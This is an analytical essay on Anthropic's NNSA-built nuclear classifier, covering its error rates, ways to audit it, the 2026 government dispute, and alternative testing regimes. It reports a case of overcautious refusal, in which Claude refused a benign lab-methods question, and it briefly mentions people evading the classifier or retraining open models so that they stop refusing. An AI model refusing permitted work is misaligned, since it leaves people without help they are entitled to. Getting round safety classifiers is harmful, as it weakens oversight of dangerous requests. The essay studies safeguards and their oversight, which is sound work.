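A false alarm can leave a researcher without any answer. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about a laboratory method for finding microbes in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while all the other models compared, including several open-weight ones, answered. The refusal cost half as much as one model's complete answer. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks, and says that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

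False alarms also make it harder to measure what models can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic's system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

These drawbacks would matter more if Anthropic used the nuclear classifier to block answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly block an answer in about 10,000 of the million conversations in the earlier example. Anthropic can tolerate a higher false positive rate as long as the classifier only flags conversations and the second review works.

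### What would settle the question

The false positive rate would be the easiest number to measure. Anthropic could count the nuclear conversations that the classifier checks and calculate the share it flags. Because real misuse is so rare, that share would nearly equal the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct in the million-conversation example, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. A test with no errors would need about 30,000 benign conversations to show this, compared with the 81 or so in Anthropic's test. Live traffic could supply that many, and publishing the flag rate would not reveal the NNSA's indicators or any user's conversation.

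The detection rate is much harder to measure on live traffic, because someone has to find the conversations the classifier missed. In the example, there are about five of these among the 990,000 conversations it did not flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one the classifier missed.

Planting test conversations in the live system, as Anthropic's red teamers did by accident, would be more practical. With 1,000 planted conversations, Anthropic could measure a detection rate near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. The result would be most useful if specialists who had not worked on the indicators wrote the conversations and sometimes disguised their purpose or spread a project over many chats. Anthropic would also need to report results separately for each kind of request, since a good average can hide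 a subject that the classifier nearly always misses. Weapons scientists could then grade Claude's answers in the missed conversations and release only how many of those answers would have been of real help.

Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test Anthropic's systems, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

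Anthropic does not appear to have published new performance figures for the nuclear classifier since August 2025. Its January 2026 results combine all the CBRN categories, and its later announcements about false alarms concern biology.

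## Whether a secret, voluntary partnership can be relied on

Anthropic could publish most of the missing error rates, but nobody outside the company can force it to. Outsiders know even less about the NNSA's tests of Claude. Anyone who relies on the classifier is therefore relying on the company and the agency to keep cooperating and to report honestly on work that almost nobody else can see. That cooperation came under threat six months after Anthropic announced the classifier.

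### The order of February 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had nothing to do with the classifier. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Trump gave agencies six months to phase Claude out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no American company had received that label before.

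Salem, citing The Washington Post, writes that the quarrel came to a head over the hypothetical question of whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States.

The order affected the NNSA because the agency is part of the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". One of those uses was at Lawrence Livermore, where Anthropic had opened Claude to about 10,000 people for research that includes nuclear deterrence. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* lists the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory as another user. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found defence contractors and federally funded laboratories unsure whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

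The order may not have covered red teaming, because an agency that tests Claude for dangerous knowledge has to run the software but doesn't depend on it. But Trump also wrote that the government would "not do business with them again", and a cautious official might well have paused the tests until lawyers decided what that meant.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued, and most of the later rulings favored the company. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban, restoring the situation before Trump's announcement. The Energy Department has a copy of her order on its website. In April a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in a second case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to continue working with other agencies while the cases went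 on.

On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Lin decided nearly all of the San Francisco case in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. According to MeriTalk, she also ruled against eight agencies' final decisions to stop using Anthropic's products, not counting the Pentagon's. Law&Crime reports that she made an exception for some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures. The Energy Department's review might count as an interim measure, but it is unclear whether the department was in that group or among the eight.

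The dispute continued after that. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still open. In September, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### Whether the tests and the classifier survived

None of this shows whether the NNSA kept testing Claude. Neither side appears to have announced the result of the review, a halt to the tests or their resumption. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's reliance on the NNSA, came out a few weeks before Trump's order. The September card has no section on nuclear risk. The joint work on the classifier may have ended by December 2025, when Anthropic announced a wider partnership with the Energy Department and listed the classifier among its "past projects".

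The classifier could easily still be running after the break. It is Anthropic's software, runs on Anthropic's traffic, and was built from a list the company already has, so Anthropic can operate it day to day without the NNSA. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it switched the classifier off, or to have confirmed recently that it is still on.

The company's threat report of September 2026 provides slight evidence on this question. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. There may have been no nuclear misuse to find, Anthropic may have preferred not to publish a case, or the classifier may have found none because it was off.

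Without the NNSA's help the classifier would go out of date, though probably slowly. The physics of a nuclear weapon isn't changing, so a list of worrying topics from 2025 should still be mostly right several years later. But the way people use Claude is changing quickly. They now give it long tasks with software tools, and the signs of a weapons project may look different in those tasks than in a chat.

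### What the break says about voluntary arrangements

Relations between Anthropic and the administration stayed unstable even after the courts intervened. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models over cybersecurity concerns, and they went offline. It had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the episode partly to personality clashes that followed a White House-led effort to repair relations. Also in June, parts of the Pentagon's National Security Agency lost access to one of the new models amid the supply-chain dispute, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

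In this case the pressure came from the government, which was Anthropic's customer, its adviser on nuclear danger and, from March, its opponent in court. Critics of voluntary safeguards usually worry instead that the company will drop them once they become inconvenient. A judge can protect the company from unlawful punishment but can't easily make officials work with it. Judge Lin's March order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, and an NNSA official who decided that testing Claude was no longer worth the trouble would probably be just as free to stop.

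A law requiring the NNSA to test frontier models would make the tests harder to cancel. A president could not end the programme with a social media post, although officials could still carry it out slowly or badly.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the quarrel put future improvements at risk but not the existing safeguard. Anthropic has the classifier and the list, and the NNSA can offer the same list to another company. This is a good reply as long as Anthropic keeps the classifier running, but it is unclear how anyone else would know whether it does.

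### What outsiders can check

The NNSA decided which subjects are dangerous and then confirmed that the classifier labelled the test prompts correctly. No independent body appears to have checked either judgement. If the NNSA's list of subjects leaves out something important, the public is unlikely to find out. If the list is too broad, it burdens people such as arms control researchers and historians, who, unlike Howard Morland, get no hearing before a judge and may never learn that Anthropic flagged their conversations.

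There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A published list would show people which words to avoid, and detailed test results could reveal which of Claude's answers were correct. Even general discussion can draw people's attention to a dangerous idea. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page about the nuclear work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such risks "attention hazards". The Forum therefore has experts review its nuclear material before publishing it.

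But these reasons don't apply to everything the two partners have kept secret. An attacker would learn very little from a list of the models the NNSA has tested, the dates of the tests or the classifier's false positive rate. The share of traffic the classifier checks is a harder case, because a low number might encourage someone to risk being caught.

Anthropic could also safely confirm that the classifier is on. Confirmation matters because the company's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access without those classifiers, according to The Next Web, and outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even people with basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological weapon. The public knows about this because Anthropic disclosed it in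 a risk report. Anthropic's policy no longer has a nuclear threshold, so a similar gap in the nuclear classifier might never appear in such a report.

### Reviewers with security clearances

To check the part that has to stay secret, the partners could bring in reviewers who have security clearances but work for neither of them. Judge Warren offered to appoint a similar panel in the *Progressive* case. The reviewers could read the NNSA's list, try to get dangerous questions past the classifier and look at the test results. They could then publish a page or two on whether the list was sensible, how often the classifier failed and whether any version of Claude had given worrying answers.

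The public would still have to trust the panel, but would no longer depend only on the people who did the work. The main difficulty would be finding members. Most Americans who know enough about weapon design have spent their careers in the NNSA's laboratories, so a panel of retired weapons scientists might share the agency's blind spots.

Anthropic has accepted outside scrutiny of other risks. In its June system card, Anthropic (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how far the new model could automate AI research. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The review takes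 account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

This is a useful precedent, but Anthropic can't repeat it alone for nuclear risk. It could show METR its own evidence about automated research, but for nuclear weapons it has only the NNSA's summary, so the agency would have to invite the reviewers.

### Other developers and the Frontier Model Forum

More than a year after Anthropic offered the classifier as a blueprint, no other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the classifier or that the NNSA has red teamed its models in the same way. The newsroom on the Forum's nuclear page lists one item, an Axios story about Anthropic's original announcement. Other companies may be using the classifier without saying so, but if they are, outsiders can't count on it and users with bad intentions have no reason to expect it.

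The Forum did take up the subject in 2025, when it held online and in-person workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), it left weapons development aside because of the secrecy around it and studied the security of nuclear materials and facilities instead.

The experts warned that AI could help someone plan an attack. They also raised the less obvious danger that someone could use it to write convincing false messages to a plant's staff, such as a fake email from a manager, or to identify employees who might be willing to help. A filter for questions about weapon design would probably miss these requests because they don't involve nuclear physics.

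The update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's post, but it does not recommend that the Forum's members adopt one. The Forum was still unsure what further measures are needed and which industry should take them. It hopes to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information. More companies could run such tests than could work with the NNSA, but, like OpenAI's test of o1, they could not check the secret steps.

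If only some developers adopt the classifier, a careful user can switch to a chatbot without it, but many people don't. In March, August and November 2025, Anthropic published reports about catching malicious users, and people still tried to develop conventional weapons with Claude in the months that followed.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't filter conversations that people have with it on their own computers. The developer could release a classifier with the weights, but users can run the model without it. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and they have no account that the developer could close.

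Companies that host open models could cover part of this gap by running the classifier on their own traffic. Many people use the largest open models through these companies because the models need expensive hardware. But Anthropic or the NNSA would then have to share sensitive material with far more firms, which would make it easier for someone to get a copy of the classifier and practise evading it.

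Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The Oxford study found that this made models resistant to later tampering on biological threats, but the Frontier Model Forum considers the method's effectiveness "an open research question". Nuclear operators and governments could also be more careful about what they put online. This would limit what open and closed models can find in future, but it would not affect documents that people have already copied.

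Testing an open model before its release would probably help the most, because the developer can still decide not to release it. But a test arranged by the American government covers only developers that take part. The NNSA could hardly give its list of indicators to a Chinese company, and the company would be unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American weapons laboratory. When a developer doesn't take part, Americans can probably rely only on physical security and tighter control of sensitive information.

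### Secret data and company models

Some critics also worry that these partnerships give private companies access to sensitive government data. The AI Now Institute, for example, has warned about models trained on such data. The classifier gives little cause for this concern, because Anthropic received an unclassified list and summary results. The concern applies more directly to the weapons laboratories' own use of AI.

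A week after Anthropic announced the classifier, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced the agreement with OpenAI in January and mentioned their earlier work together on AI safety and on o1's reasoning abilities. That earlier work doesn't show that the laboratory tested o1 for nuclear weapons knowledge.

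Running a model on secret data, unlike training it on that data, leaves its weights unchanged. When a scientist gives the model a classified document, it uses the text to write an answer. The computer may keep a record of the exchange, but Los Alamos installed the models on its own classified machine, so that record should stay there, and OpenAI's public models learn nothing from it.

Training changes a model's weights, so a laboratory that trained a copy of a company's model on weapons data would have to treat the copy as secret and keep it off the company's commercial servers. Neither the NNSA nor Los Alamos mentions training on secret data in its announcement.

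Running a model on a classified machine still involves some risk. Company engineers may need access to the machine for repairs, and someone could move one of the model's answers to the wrong network. These are familiar problems for a weapons laboratory, which has to manage them with any supplier's software.

It is less clear whether the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science, involves training Claude on the department's data. Anthropic's December 2025 partnership with the department was part of the mission. The company wrote that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research and "use this context" to help scientists, which sounds like giving Claude documents to read. Anthropic also hopes to use what it learns about cooperation between scientists and AI to improve its tools, but it doesn't mention training Claude on the data.

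But the government does want companies to train models on laboratory data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes decades of archived scientific data that the laboratories could prepare for this purpose. Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to develop new AI models with industry. Most of the archived data is probably ordinary science, but somebody has to separate it from the rest. Checking each file may not be enough, because a large collection of open documents can itself be classified.

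These arrangements also complicate the NNSA's role as a tester. Its laboratories want to use the companies' models, so the agency has some reason to hope the models pass. This is another argument for outside reviewers.

### Other ways to organise the testing

The nearest alternative is the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, Axios reported, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release. CAISI works with several companies on several kinds of risk, so a dispute with one company would not necessarily end the programme. But its testing is also voluntary, and Biden's memorandum assigned it only unclassified tests.

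In August 2026 the White House was also working directly with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" approach, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Such measures would be as hard for outsiders to check as the nuclear partnership, and just as vulnerable to a change of mood in the White House.

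Anthropic has accepted that Congress could take on a larger role. In its June 2026 policy framework, the company discusses federal testing for catastrophic risks and licences for the organisations that evaluate models (Anthropic, 2026). Following the federal rules would not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. If a licence for nuclear evaluators came with a security clearance, the licensed evaluators could also serve as the independent reviewers that the NNSA's tests lack.

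The ATOMIC Act would go furthest towards making nuclear testing permanent:

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Can testers use nuclear secrets? | Could a president end it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA partnership | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| CAISI testing | Yes | Not under the 2024 memorandum | Probably |
| ATOMIC Act, if Congress passes it | Not if it meets the bill's thresholds | Probably, through the national laboratories | No |
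| California's SB 53 | No, but it requires a published framework and no nuclear test | No | No |

Britain could in principle provide a second opinion. Its AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's systems, it has its own weapons scientists, and a 1958 agreement allows it to exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States. Neither Britain nor any other country appears to have announced a nuclear classifier of its own. A British test could continue even if Anthropic and the White House quarrelled, but Britain would probably need American consent to share anything based on Restricted Data with the company.
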